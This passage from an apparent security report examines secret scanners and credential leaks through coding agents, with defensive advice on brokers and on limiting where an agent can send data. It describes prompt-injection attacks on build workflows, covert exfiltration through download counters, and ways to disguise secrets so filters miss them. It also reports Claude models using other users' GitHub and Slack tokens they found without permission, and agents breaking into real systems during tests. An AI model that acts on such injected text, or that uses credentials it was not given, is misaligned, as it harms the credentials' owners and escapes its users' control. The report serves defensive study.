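No scanner had both high precision and high recall. GitHub's had the highest precision but missed almost two thirds of the secrets, while SpectralOps found two thirds of them but raised 1.5 million alerts. Private keys make up 63% of the distinct secrets and are easy to recognize by their header line, which inflates most of the scanners' results. Only 60 of the distinct secrets are passwords, too few to measure how well scanners find them.

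Even these recall figures are probably too high. SecretBench drew its candidates from matches to 761 regular expressions, so a secret that matches no pattern is unlikely to be in the dataset. *AssetHarvester* (2024) adds that TruffleHog and Gitleaks were used to assemble the dataset, which may have given those two tools an advantage. *AssetHarvester* followed values through the code instead of looking only at their form, and found 86 database secrets missing from SecretBench.

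Basak and colleagues also matched alerts to secrets only approximately. They credit GitHub's scanner with finding 1,606 distinct secrets but list only 1,292 correct alerts, so they may have counted some alerts for more than one secret. The scanners have changed since 2023, so the table is better evidence of the trade-off between precision and recall than of which scanner to use now.

CredData, a dataset from Samsung, is a harder test because 30% of its 4,583 credentials are passwords and another 23% are generic secrets. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) compares scanners on CredData. Gitleaks had a precision of 52.5%, similar to its result on SecretBench, but its recall was only 24.4%. Samsung's own scanner, CredSweeper, which combines rules with machine learning, reached 91.6% precision and 80.7% recall. CredSweeper may have an advantage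 on Samsung's own dataset, but the gap is large enough to suggest that detecting passwords is feasible.

### Secrets missed without any disguise

A scanner can miss a structured secret because of an ordinary character next to it. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, a researcher generated credentials from scanners' own rules, placed each in 12 realistic settings, such as a quoted value or a function argument, and checked whether the right rule still reported it. The researcher's own scanner, one of three tested, detected at least 99.76% of credentials in ten settings, but only 52.33% when the credential ended in a hyphen.

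The cause was a common notation that requires a "word boundary" at the end of the key, a point where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character. There is no word boundary between a hyphen and a quotation mark, so when a quoted key ended in a hyphen, rules that required an exact length missed it and rules that allowed a range of lengths reported a shortened version. If a key's last character is chosen at random from 64 symbols including the hyphen, this happens to one key in 64 on average.

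Gitleaks had a different fault. It accepted only certain characters immediately after a secret, so it missed secrets of six of the nine credential types it could detect. TruffleHog had neither problem but covered the fewest types. Programmers can fix such faults once they know about them, though the study's first repair attempt made two other rules fail completely.

Passwords in shell commands are harder to detect. Apiiro ran Gitleaks and TruffleHog on the 1,122 Claude Code settings files where it had found secrets. According to Cornelißen, neither scanner found anything in 215 of them (19%). A password that follows PGPASSWORD= or a database program's password option can look like any other word, so a scanner has no format to match.

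The two scanners together therefore found something in at most 81% of the files. Their recall for individual secrets was probably lower, since a file counted as found even if a scanner detected only one of its secrets. Apiiro also had no way to count secrets that its own method missed. However, the scanners were not limited to known providers' formats. According to IT Post, 636 secrets matched such a format. Those secrets can be in at most 636 files, so the scanners must have flagged something else in at least 271 of the 907 files where they raised an alert, unless they recognised many formats that Apiiro did not.

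Gorijala found a larger gap in live web applications. Four classes of credential made up 98 of the 194 known secrets, and nearly every scanner in the test missed them. The largest class, with 54 secrets, was a type of Microsoft subscription key that the scanners had no suitable rule for. Such a rule is easy to add, but a similar gap can open when another service introduces a new format.

### What language models add

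People recognise a password in a shell command from the surrounding text. A language model can use the same clues, so adding one to a scanner should help it find more unstructured secrets and reject more placeholders.

A June 2025 study by Biringa and Kul appears to show a large improvement in detection. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to convert credentials from CredData into lists of numbers, then trained a small classifier on those lists. They report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.985, compared with 0.858 for CredSweeper and 0.333 for Gitleaks.

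This comparison is unfair because Biringa and Kul's classifier had a much easier task. It sorts strings into eight types of credential, such as passwords and private keys, and Biringa and Kul describe no category for strings that aren't credentials. The other tools had to find a few thousand credentials in more than 19 million lines of code. The result shows that a language model can distinguish types of credential, but not how many false alarms the method would raise on ordinary code.

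GitHub's newer system addresses false alarms by using a small language model to check strings that regular expressions flag as possible secrets (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code*). The model, ModernBERT, which GitHub trained for this task, scores each string using the file path, variable names and nearby code. If the score exceeds a threshold, GitHub raises an alert or blocks the upload. The training data included misleading cases such as checksums and passwords from documentation. GitHub's engineers grouped near-duplicates before splitting the data, so that the model wouldn't be tested on near-copies of its training examples.

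GitHub's previous system used a large language model. The new one cut the median scan time by 86% and the cost of running the model by more than 98%. Ozturkler and Fu also report that "weighted acceptance" rose by 11.5%. This presumably reflects how often people treat alerts as correct. If so, it is closer to precision than to recall, because people can't accept an alert that the scanner never raised.

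The model also can't find a secret unless one of the regular expressions matches it first, though GitHub can make those expressions looser than before because the model removes most of the extra false alarms. Machine learning doesn't guarantee good precision either. In Basak and colleagues' comparison, two products that used it had precisions of 25% and less than 1%.

### GitHub's push protection

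GitHub's push protection blocks uploads that contain a recognised secret unless the developer overrides it. *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that push protection blocks about 30% of the new secrets GitHub detects. GitHub finds the other 70% only after they are in the repository's history, and owners who revoke a credential by hand take about 40 days on average. *Secret protection must scale with software* (Havens, 2026) explains GitHub's plans to extend push protection.

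The 30% figure covers every type of secret that GitHub can detect, but by default push protection blocks only formats that GitHub considers precise enough. According to GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories*, its secret scanning covers more than 200 types of token from over 180 services. Truffle Security found that 51.8% of the live credentials in its scan of public repositories were in formats that push protection does not block by default, including 51,067 login strings for MongoDB databases and 33,343 Google API keys. GitHub deliberately leaves out Google keys because public map keys have the same format as Gemini keys.

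Truffle Security's and GitHub's figures roughly agree. Truffle Security estimates that push protection halves the leak rate for the secrets it recognises. If 48 of every 100 leaked secrets are of a recognised type, then push protection blocked another 48, which is 32% of the 148 that would have leaked without it. The close match with GitHub's 30% is partly luck, since about 63% of the credentials in Truffle Security's scan leaked before GitHub turned push protection on by default in February 2024.

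GitHub found no statistically detectable trend in the share of screened public uploads that contained secrets between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026, a period when coding agents spread rapidly. The number of uploads screened grew by a factor of 2.84, while the number containing a secret grew by a factor of 2.59. Any effect of coding agents on the leak rate per upload was therefore either small or offset by something else. These figures cover only secrets in supported formats, which exclude ordinary passwords.

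In October 2026, GitHub announced that it would add its ModernBERT model to push protection to catch passwords and other unstructured secrets. It expects the change to more than double the number of secrets that push protection can stop. Even if the share stopped doubled from 30% to 60%, 40% of newly detected secrets would still get through.

The change will also reach only some repositories. According to GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026), an organisation must have a paid plan, an administrator must turn the feature on, and each check costs credits even if it blocks nothing. A hobbyist with a free public repository would not get it. Copilot users will be able to run the same check through a separate security review command, but it will be off by default and also cost credits.

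GitHub has also added a later checkpoint. *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (2026) describes a rule that stops a team from merging proposed code until somebody has resolved every secret alert the code triggered. By default, the rule covers only secrets in known providers' formats. The secret is already in the repository by then, so the rule mainly ensures that somebody deals with the alert.

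### The argument from disguise

All these measurements concern secrets in their original form. The argument that filters can't be relied on against deliberate evasion has three premises:

1. A filter makes its decision from the text that passes through it.
2. A person or an agent that can compute can re-express a secret in a form that the recipient can turn back into the original.
3. A useful filter must let through a very large range of ordinary text.

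The conclusion is that a filter's recall against deliberate evasion has no guaranteed minimum.

The argument needs the third premise because a filter that blocked everything would have perfect recall. If a filter lets through at least 2¹²⁸ different messages, the sender and recipient can assign a different harmless message to every possible 128-bit key. Far more than 2¹²⁸ acceptable paragraphs of English exist, so any filter that lets people write freely also allows this in principle, although better rules can make disguise harder.

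Good results against tested disguises give no assurance that a filter will catch an untested one. This does not mean that filters catch few disguised secrets in practice, or that disguise is common.

Different disguises affect different checks. Encoding changes a key's characters, including its prefix, but the result often still looks random enough to exceed an entropy threshold. Splitting a key leaves pieces too short to match a format rule. Rewording a secret in ordinary language can defeat both format and entropy checks. An image contains no text for an ordinary scanner to search, although the unnamed commercial product in Basak and colleagues' comparison can search images and scanned documents for secrets.

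*PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) measured how eight such transformations affect detection. TruffleHog detected 67.6% of the secrets before transformation, but less than 10% under five of the eight transformations. Another open-source scanner, detect-secrets, fell from 98.6% to as little as 4.1%. The paper's own system, also called PRISM, stayed at 95.9% or above.

The drop for the two ordinary scanners is so large that the details of the test hardly matter. PRISM's result needs more caution because the researchers both designed the system and chose the disguises, so other disguises could bring the figure below 95.9%. The test may also have been small. All four exact percentages are consistent with a test of 74 secrets, in which case each secret would account for 1.4 percentage points.

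Unlike a scanner, PRISM monitors a model while it is writing and combines 16 signals into a risk score. One signal is a sudden drop in the model's uncertainty about what comes next, which often happens when a model starts to copy a key. PRISM can then mask the text or stop the model before the key is complete. In a test with 2,000 tasks and a chain of four agents, a secret leaked in 71.2% of tasks without any defence and in none with PRISM.

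To do this, PRISM needs the model's probabilities, which commercial services often don't provide. It also monitors only what the model writes. If an agent runs a program that reads a secret and sends it somewhere, the secret may never appear in the model's output.

Developers also disguise secrets, usually without meaning to evade a scanner. In Gorijala's study of web applications, 37 of the 194 known secrets were encrypted, with the decryption key stored in the same place. Pattern matching can't find such a credential because it doesn't exist as readable text until a program decrypts it. Anyone who understands the code can easily decrypt it, so the encryption does little to prevent misuse. Claude Opus, which Gorijala also used to compile the list of known secrets, identified 32 of the 37.

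### How much the argument matters in practice

Most leaks are accidental, and people don't disguise secrets they don't know they are leaking. Of the 520 leaky agent skills that Chen and colleagues confirmed, 437 leaked secrets through carelessness and 83 were malicious. A filter that catches only undisguised secrets would still help with most leaks of that kind.

However, a deliberate leak is more likely to cause damage, because somebody is waiting to use the secret. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 leaks are accidental and 2% of those lead to misuse, while the other ten are deliberate and all lead to misuse. Without a filter, about 30 leaks lead to misuse. A filter that stops 80% of the accidental leaks and 10% of the deliberate ones reduces that to about 13, nine of them deliberate. As this made-up example shows, a filter can prevent more than half of the misuse while stopping very few deliberate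 leaks.

Filters can also decode common encodings before they search, which is useful even without an attacker because many programs store credentials in encoded form. But a filter that tries ten decoders on every text, in up to three layers, has 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 extra versions to search, and each could trigger a false alarm. An attacker can still evade the filter by using a single transformation that it doesn't try.

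A more powerful method is to search for the exact secrets an organisation already has. If a company keeps its credentials in a central store, a filter can look for those strings without relying on a format, keyword or entropy threshold. It would find a database password in a shell command as easily as a Google key. Long random strings would cause almost no false alarms, but a common word used as a password, such as "sunshine", would cause many. The main weakness is that the filter can find only the secrets on its list, and an employee may paste a key that comes from a personal account or a customer.

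PRISM includes a version of this method as a backup. It stores a hash of every eight-character sequence in each registered secret and compares these with hashes of the model's output. A hash is a fixed-length value that a program computes from a string and that can't be directly reversed. Because the sequences are short, the check can find part of a key as well as the whole. The list of hashes still needs protection, because eight characters from 64 symbols carry only 48 bits of entropy, and one modern graphics card could try every combination within hours. Disguising the secret also changes the sequences, so exact matching fails unless the filter decodes the text first.

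Limiting where an agent can send data is the best defence against disguised secrets, because it doesn't depend on recognising them. If an agent can connect only to a few approved addresses, it can't send a key directly to an attacker's server in any form. This works only if outsiders can't read what the agent sends to those addresses. Many companies would approve GitHub, for example, but coding agents published 13,000 internal screenshots there.

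## How attackers obtain secrets through agents

In theft through an agent, an outsider uses a coding agent, or the files and programs around it, to obtain a secret or exploit the access the secret gives. This can happen in four ways, and a defence against one may not protect against another.

| Route | What the attacker controls | Must the model follow the attacker's instructions? | Does the attacker get the secret? |
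|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions make the agent reveal a secret | Text that the agent reads | Yes | Yes |
| A malicious project file redirects the agent's software | Settings that the software loads | No | Yes |
| Malware collects credentials from the machine | A program running on the machine | No | Yes |
| Injected instructions make the agent use its access | Text that the agent reads | Yes | No |

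### Secrets in build systems

A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it can mistake a command in a bug report for one from its user. Prompt injection exploits this. If the agent can read a secret and also publish or send text, an attacker can inject a command to leak the secret.

Build systems are an obvious target because they often hold the publishing tokens and cloud credentials they need to test, package and release a project's code automatically. GitHub calls these automated jobs workflows. Many projects have added an agent to a workflow to sort their issues, the public messages in which anyone with an account can report a bug. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* reports that more than 12,000 public workflows use Claude Code Action, Anthropic's ready-made component, and more than 1,000 use the equivalent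 for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. These counts cover all public workflows that use the components, whether or not they are vulnerable.

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security demonstrated that an outsider could use text to reach build-system secrets at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested each agent in its maker's own repository with the default settings, so a user's configuration could not explain the results. A single public issue could be enough for an attack, according to *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026). The flaws had a common cause. One part of the software labelled something safe, and a later part relied on that label even though it had more power than the original decision had allowed for.

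Anthropic repaired Claude Code Action three times because Meged found a new way to extract secrets after each of the first two repairs. The first flaw was in a check on shell commands. After Anthropic removed access to the shell, Meged extracted secrets through file-reading commands that needed no approval, and later through the public download counters on Hugging Face.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) gives the official description of the Hugging Face flaw. (INCIBE is Spain's cybersecurity institute, and a CVE is an entry in an international catalogue of software flaws.) Claude Code had approved the whole Hugging Face website in advance, including files that anyone can upload, so the agent could request them without asking. Hugging Face counts each request as a download, so an injected agent could pass information to an attacker who watched the download counts by choosing which files to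 request. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163. The flaw's severity is hard to judge from its scores, since the entry rates it 6.0 out of 10 (medium) on the newer scale and 9.1 (critical) on the older one.

Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), describes two faults in Gemini CLI. When the tool ran without a user present, it automatically trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it, even if an outsider had supplied the contents. In a mode that approves actions automatically, it also ignored detailed limits on which commands the agent could run. The advisory has the maximum severity score of 10. Gemini CLI now requires someone to mark a folder as trusted and applies the command limits in the automatic mode.

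Google also credits a researcher at Pillar Security, which sells AI security products. According to Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, researchers started from a public issue and gained Editor access, which permits changes to most resources, on a Google Cloud project. They did this partly by using a leaked credentials file for OIDC, a standard that lets build jobs obtain temporary credentials instead of permanent keys. Because these credentials expire quickly, a thief can do less with them later, but an attack that runs inside the job can use them immediately.

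In OpenAI's case, a Codex workflow ran in two passes that shared a workspace. An attacker could use the first pass to plant instructions in a file there. The other pass, which had greater privileges, then read that file and treated it as trustworthy. OpenAI's repair was to run the passes as separate jobs, each isolated from the other. All the flaws Meged presented now have patches, according to Witts.

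Other researchers had found different vulnerabilities in Claude Code Action. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that the action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted text from GitHub. According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, this happened because Claude Code's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox that covered shell commands. GMO Flatt Security found that one mode of the action did not check whether a human account had triggered it, which let outsiders start a workflow with text of their choice. According to trackr.live, RyotaK, the researcher behind that finding, reported about fifty ways around the agent's permission controls. Patching one of them is therefore little evidence that no others remain.

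Patches also help only the people who install them. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes an earlier set of flaws that a researcher named Guan reported to the three vendors. Anthropic rated the severity of its flaw 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100, and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, paid $500. None of the vendors published an advisory or a CVE, so users who had pinned their workflows to an older version may never have learned that they were exposed. Google's advisory and Anthropic's CVE for the later flaws were an improvement. The problem continued after the Black Hat patches. In November, Antipov (2026) reported in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* that a Codex agent in a build job had obtained GitHub tokens despite its sandbox.

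Most of these cases are researchers' demonstrations, but at least one real theft followed the same pattern. In February 2026, attackers compromised a workflow that used Claude Code Action in the repository of Cline, an open-source coding agent. They stole the token Cline uses to publish its npm package and released a malicious version, which contained an unauthorised agent and stayed available for about eight hours. This account comes from trackr.live, which cites a news report citing RyotaK, so the details deserve some caution.

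### Project files that redirect the tool

An attacker may be able to exploit an agent's settings without persuading the model of anything. A repository can contain these settings as well as code, so that everyone on a team gets the same agent behaviour. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), from the security company Check Point, describes three flaws in how Claude Code handled these settings.

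| Cause | Consequence | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands in the project's settings ran without separate approval once the user had agreed to trust the project | The attacker's code ran on the developer's machine | July 21, 2025 | August 26, 2025 |
| A project could approve its own MCP servers | The attacker's code ran before the user could read the trust question | September 3, 2025 | September 22, 2025 |
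| A project could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests | The developer's Anthropic API key went to the attacker | October 28, 2025 | December 28, 2025 |

Code that runs on a developer's machine can read whatever the developer can read, so the first two flaws put every credential there at risk. The API key flaw was narrower but easier to overlook. Opening a malicious project was enough to leak the key, because Claude Code sent its first requests, each containing the full key, before the user had answered whether they trusted the project.

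The stolen key could also harm people other than its owner, because Anthropic lets several keys share a workspace of stored files. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a thief with one key could add files to the workspace and read or delete those already there, including files that colleagues had uploaded with their own keys, despite a restriction on downloading them. The thief could also run up charges.

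Anthropic's fix was to hold back all requests until the user agrees to trust the project. A developer who clicks "yes" out of habit may still be at risk. Few people read an agent's settings files before opening a project, so it is also hard for them to judge whether to trust it.

Even a model that never followed hidden instructions would not have prevented this attack, because the surrounding software acted before the model did anything. The weakness also affects other companies' agents, not just Anthropic's. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws across seven coding agents that let a project's Git configuration run an attacker's commands. Four of the flaws had no patch when the article appeared in September.

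### Malware on the developer's machine

Malware usually runs with the developer's permissions, and it can easily find the files where coding agents leave secrets because those files are in folders with the same names on every machine.

The attack on Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, was an early example of malware that used coding agents to search for secrets. On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx packages on npm. When a developer installed one, a script collected GitHub and npm tokens, private login keys, environment variables and cryptocurrency wallets. It also checked for the command-line agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it ran the agent with permission prompts switched off and instructed it to search for files likely to contain wallets or keys. The script then uploaded the results to a new public repository under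 the victim's GitHub account. GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets in these repositories, including keys for AI services.

The Nx script gave the agent its instructions just as a user would, so training a model to ignore commands hidden in web pages would not have helped. It matters more whether the model refuses harmful requests, and the two abilities don't necessarily improve together. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. But when tested as an agent without Anthropic's additional production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, which can look very similar to malicious requests.

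The Nx and Cline attacks each began with a faulty GitHub workflow that gave the attackers a publishing token. They used it to publish malicious packages, which reached other developers' machines that held more tokens. Build systems are therefore worth attacking even if they seem to hold few secrets.

### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write in a system folder on a shared computer. The compiler kept usage statistics in that folder, which also held the company's billing records. A user who had no right to change those records told the compiler to save debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

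A coding agent with a login can use its access to follow instructions in any text it reads, including text written by an attacker. Levi's *GitLost* describes an attack that the security company Noma found on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a product that runs agents inside repositories. An outsider posted an issue containing instructions for the agent in an organisation's public repository. The agent followed them and pulled data from the organisation's private repositories, which the outsider had no right to see.

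The attacker didn't need the agent's credential, because the agent made the requests itself. Keeping the credential secret from everyone, including the model, would not have stopped the attack. A credential broker that adds the key to each request will also add it to requests an attacker suggested, unless it has rules about which requests to allow. Rotating the credential doesn't help either, because the agent receives the new one and keeps using it. A secret scanner won't detect the attack, because the credential is never exposed. Even the service's own records may look normal, because they show an authorised account doing things it has permission to do.

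In Hardy's example, the compiler could not tell which of its permissions it should use for which request. An agent has the same problem. If it uses the organisation's full access to sort an outsider's bug report, anyone who can write a bug report may be able to use that access. An agent that could read only the public repository would have had no private information to leak.

A confused deputy can also disclose credentials. Private repositories often contain secrets, so an attacker who can make an agent read private code has a fair chance of finding a key. The attacker can then use that key without the agent.

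### Secrets, untrusted text and an outward channel

An agent can leak a secret to an outsider through prompt injection if it can read the secret, reads text that the outsider can influence, and can send data somewhere the outsider can receive it. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to a slightly broader combination, which covers any private data. None of the three conditions is alarming alone, since developers give agents credentials to do useful work, and an agent that reads no outside text and sends nothing anywhere has few uses.

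Removing any one of them breaks this particular attack, but each leaves different problems.

| What the developer removes | What this prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets within the agent's reach | Disclosure of a credential | Injected instructions can misuse any access the agent still has, or leak private data |
| Untrusted text | Prompt injection by outsiders | The agent can leak a secret by mistake, and malware can take it |
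| The outward channel | The secret reaching the attacker | An injected agent can delete files or add harmful code, and the secret may remain in logs |

Untrusted text is hard to exclude because an agent may read it in a web page, an error message or the documentation for one of the project's packages. It may also come from a colleague's compromised account. Wiz recommends assuming that an injection will succeed whenever an attacker controls the input, then restricting who can supply input and limiting the damage. Aikido, another security company, warns against workflows that put the text of an issue directly into a prompt while the agent has access to privileged secrets and tools.

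Outward channels are hard to close because they may not look like channels. A download counter, for example, can be used to send a message, though people wouldn't normally think of it that way. An agent that answers issues also has an obvious channel, because anyone can read its answers.

An agent that sorts public issues has to read strangers' text and write public replies, so it makes sense to remove its access to secrets. It needs permission to add labels and post comments, but not a publishing token or a cloud credential. An agent that releases new versions does need the token, but it doesn't need to read strangers' text. If a project needs both agents, they have to run separately. The Codex flaw shows how easily that separation can fail, since one shared folder was enough for text from the less privileged pass to reach the more privileged one.

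### How often prompt injection succeeds

Attack success rates have fallen quickly for the best-defended models, but they vary so much between tests that a single figure is not very informative. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's own system cards and from tests by Gray Swan, a security company. The table draws on two articles by The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and two by VentureBeat.

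| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Constrained coding tasks | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, with an attacker that adapts | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards | – |
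| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | – | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | – | 2.0% after 15 |
| Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | – |

In the two coding results, Opus 4.8 appears easier to fool than the older Opus 4.6, probably because of the attacks used. According to VentureBeat, the attacks on Opus 4.8 came from a Gray Swan tool that adapts to the model's behaviour, which is a harder test than a fixed attack. The setting also matters. In a browser, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 about 31% of the time before safeguards.

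A low rate for a single attempt is little comfort if the attacker can keep trying, as anyone can by posting more issues. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate after n attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ.

The measured success rates were 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would have been 38% and 99%. Attempts are evidently not independent, presumably because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and almost always fail in others. A developer therefore can't estimate the risk to one workflow from an average, because an attacker might soon succeed against that workflow or might gain little from repeated attempts.

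No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 browser scenarios, but that is too few to rule out a small risk. If the scenarios were a random sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate would be about 2.3%. The tests were also run on Anthropic's own software, where extra safeguards may have stopped some attacks that would work elsewhere.

Opus 5's successor did about as well or better in Anthropic's tests. Cheaper models are improving too, as *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports of Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. This matters because companies often choose cheap models for repetitive jobs such as sorting issues. Comparisons with other developers' models are older. In the Gray Swan benchmark of late 2025, some attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time, but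 both companies have since replaced those models. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

These tests also measure success at many goals, and few measure credential leaks separately. A model might follow an injected request to change a setting but refuse to send a private key to a stranger, so the general rates would overstate the risk of theft. Or it might not recognise a password as sensitive, and send it. In *CredLeakBench*, which does measure credential leaks separately, every model leaked some credentials.

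Reco, a security software vendor, tests agents for five risks, including the disclosure of secrets and credentials. It gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 an overall risk score of 0.044, which it classes as low. That score combines all five risks, so it isn't a rate of credential theft. Reco describes the test as covering 10 agents, 99 scenarios and 3 points of attack, which would make 2,970 evaluations, but it reports only 431. Most combinations were apparently left out, and the choice of which to keep could have affected the score.

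### Agents that use credentials they were not given

An agent can also use someone's credential without permission when no attacker is involved. If something blocks its task, it may use a key it finds in a file to get past the obstacle. The key's owner has then lost control of it, even though no one stole it in the usual sense.

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic notes an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" and gives examples from internal use. In one, the model was not logged in to GitHub. It found another user's token and used it instead of asking its own user to log in. In another, it found a Slack token on the machine and used it to post a message from the user's account. These are individual cases, with no count of how often a model in a similar position stopped to ask.

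*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's account of cases in which Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, took dangerous or deceptive actions to reach a goal its user had set, sometimes against explicit safety limits. This behaviour is much broader than credential misuse, but it suggests that a model that has learned to finish tasks by almost any means would use a key it found to get past a login screen.

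The most serious incidents of 2026 are harder to classify. A model can break into a system through a software flaw as well as with a key it has found, so unauthorised access alone doesn't establish that it used someone's credential. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models taking part in hacking tests gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a case in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face over several days. Hacking tests are a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary programming, because the tests ask them to practise breaking in.

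Researchers could get a better measure by giving an agent ordinary tasks that it can't finish with its own permissions, and leaving another person's traceable token where the agent is likely to see it. They could then count how often the agent uses the token, asks for access or gives up. They would need to vary how clearly the token belongs to somebody else, since an agent can reasonably use a key in the project's own configuration file but not one in a colleague's home folder.

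Newer models may be less likely to make unauthorized use of credentials they find. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it was given. The comparison covers every kind of overstepping, so unauthorized use of credentials could have fallen by more or less than other kinds.

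## Keeping credentials out of the model and limiting the damage of a leak

Filters miss some secrets, and models sometimes follow an attacker's instructions. A careful developer plans for both failures by considering custody (who holds the credential when a request goes out) and authority (what the request may do).

A system can protect a credential from theft without limiting what an attacker can do with it, or the reverse. Suppose an agent holds a GitHub token that can only read one public repository. An attacker who takes over the agent can steal the token but gains almost nothing. Now suppose a different agent sends its requests through a credential broker, which adds an administrator's token. The attacker can't steal that token but can make the agent delete every repository the administrator controls, because a broker alone doesn't prevent the confused deputy problem.

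### How a brokered call works

An agent might need the list of open issues in a private repository. With a broker, the call works like this:

1. The agent writes the request without a key. It names a stored connection, or puts a placeholder where the key would normally go.
2. The request goes to the broker, which runs outside the agent's sandbox.
3. The broker compares the destination with the addresses stored for that connection. If they don't match, it refuses the request or forwards it without the key.
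4. If they do match, the broker adds the real key, usually in a header, which is a line of information that comes before the main content of the request.
5. The broker sends the request to GitHub and returns the answer to the agent.

The model sees only the request and the list of issues, so the key can't end up in a transcript, a saved approval or a generated script. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a version in which the broker runs on the developer's machine and the agent runs in a sandbox, where it sees a dummy value such as "proxy-managed".

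The broker's store has to be out of the agent's reach. Anthropic recommends running the broker outside the agent's environment, so that the key stays protected if something goes wrong inside that environment. A secrets manager isn't enough by itself. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that a program that takes a secret from secure storage and puts it in the agent's environment still exposes it to code the agent writes.

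An attacker may also be able to trick a broker that checks only the destination into revealing a credential. Anthropic's service for hosted agents lets developers choose whether the broker replaces the placeholder in request headers, the request body or both. If a developer enabled replacement in the body for requests to GitHub, a hijacked agent could in principle post a public comment containing the placeholder, and the broker would insert the real token into the comment. Allowing replacement only in headers avoids this, unless the receiving service repeats the header in an error message.

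Some credentials don't fit this design. According to 21st.dev, the broker in its toolkit for building agents can insert a key but can't compute the signatures that requests to Amazon's cloud require. It also can't supply a password to a database driver, because the driver doesn't communicate through web requests. For secrets that code needs locally, 21st.dev tells developers to use ordinary environment variables, which an agent can read. This is a large gap, since 379 of the 1,379 secrets that Apiiro found in Claude Code's local settings files were database passwords. A trusted program could run the database query and return only the result, but someone has to build and maintain that program.

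### A test of one broker

On September 27, 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested their employer's broker, Corvic Security Vault. They wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand, then ran fixed Python code in the product's sandbox with one connection at a time, either to GitHub or to FRED, an economic data service.

The code requested the account's user record through the GitHub connection without supplying a token. GitHub returned an authenticated answer, so the vault must have added the token. The researchers then found no credentials in 20 environment variables or in 12 common locations for credential files. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained a credential. OpenAI's server rejected a request for lacking a key, which indicates that the vault had not sent the GitHub token there. Two addresses from which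 cloud machines can normally obtain credentials did not respond within six seconds.

All 16 probes gave the expected result, but the FRED connection failed. The vault's record put the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the request URL, so FRED rejected the call. The researchers scored this failure separately from the probes. No key leaked, but a developer in a hurry might respond to such a failure by pasting the key into the code.

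The successful GitHub call makes the other results more convincing, because a sandbox with no internet connection would also have passed most of the probes. But the researchers looked for credential files and cloud credentials only in the FRED experiment, so they never made those checks with a working connection. Their search also relied partly on known token formats and could have missed a token in an unfamiliar format.

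The experiment did not test attacks on an agent that uses the vault. The researchers did not try redirects or a compromised destination, and no model chose which requests to make. They say the most valuable next test would be an established prompt-injection benchmark.

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding a vault. They rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two ratings.

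| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
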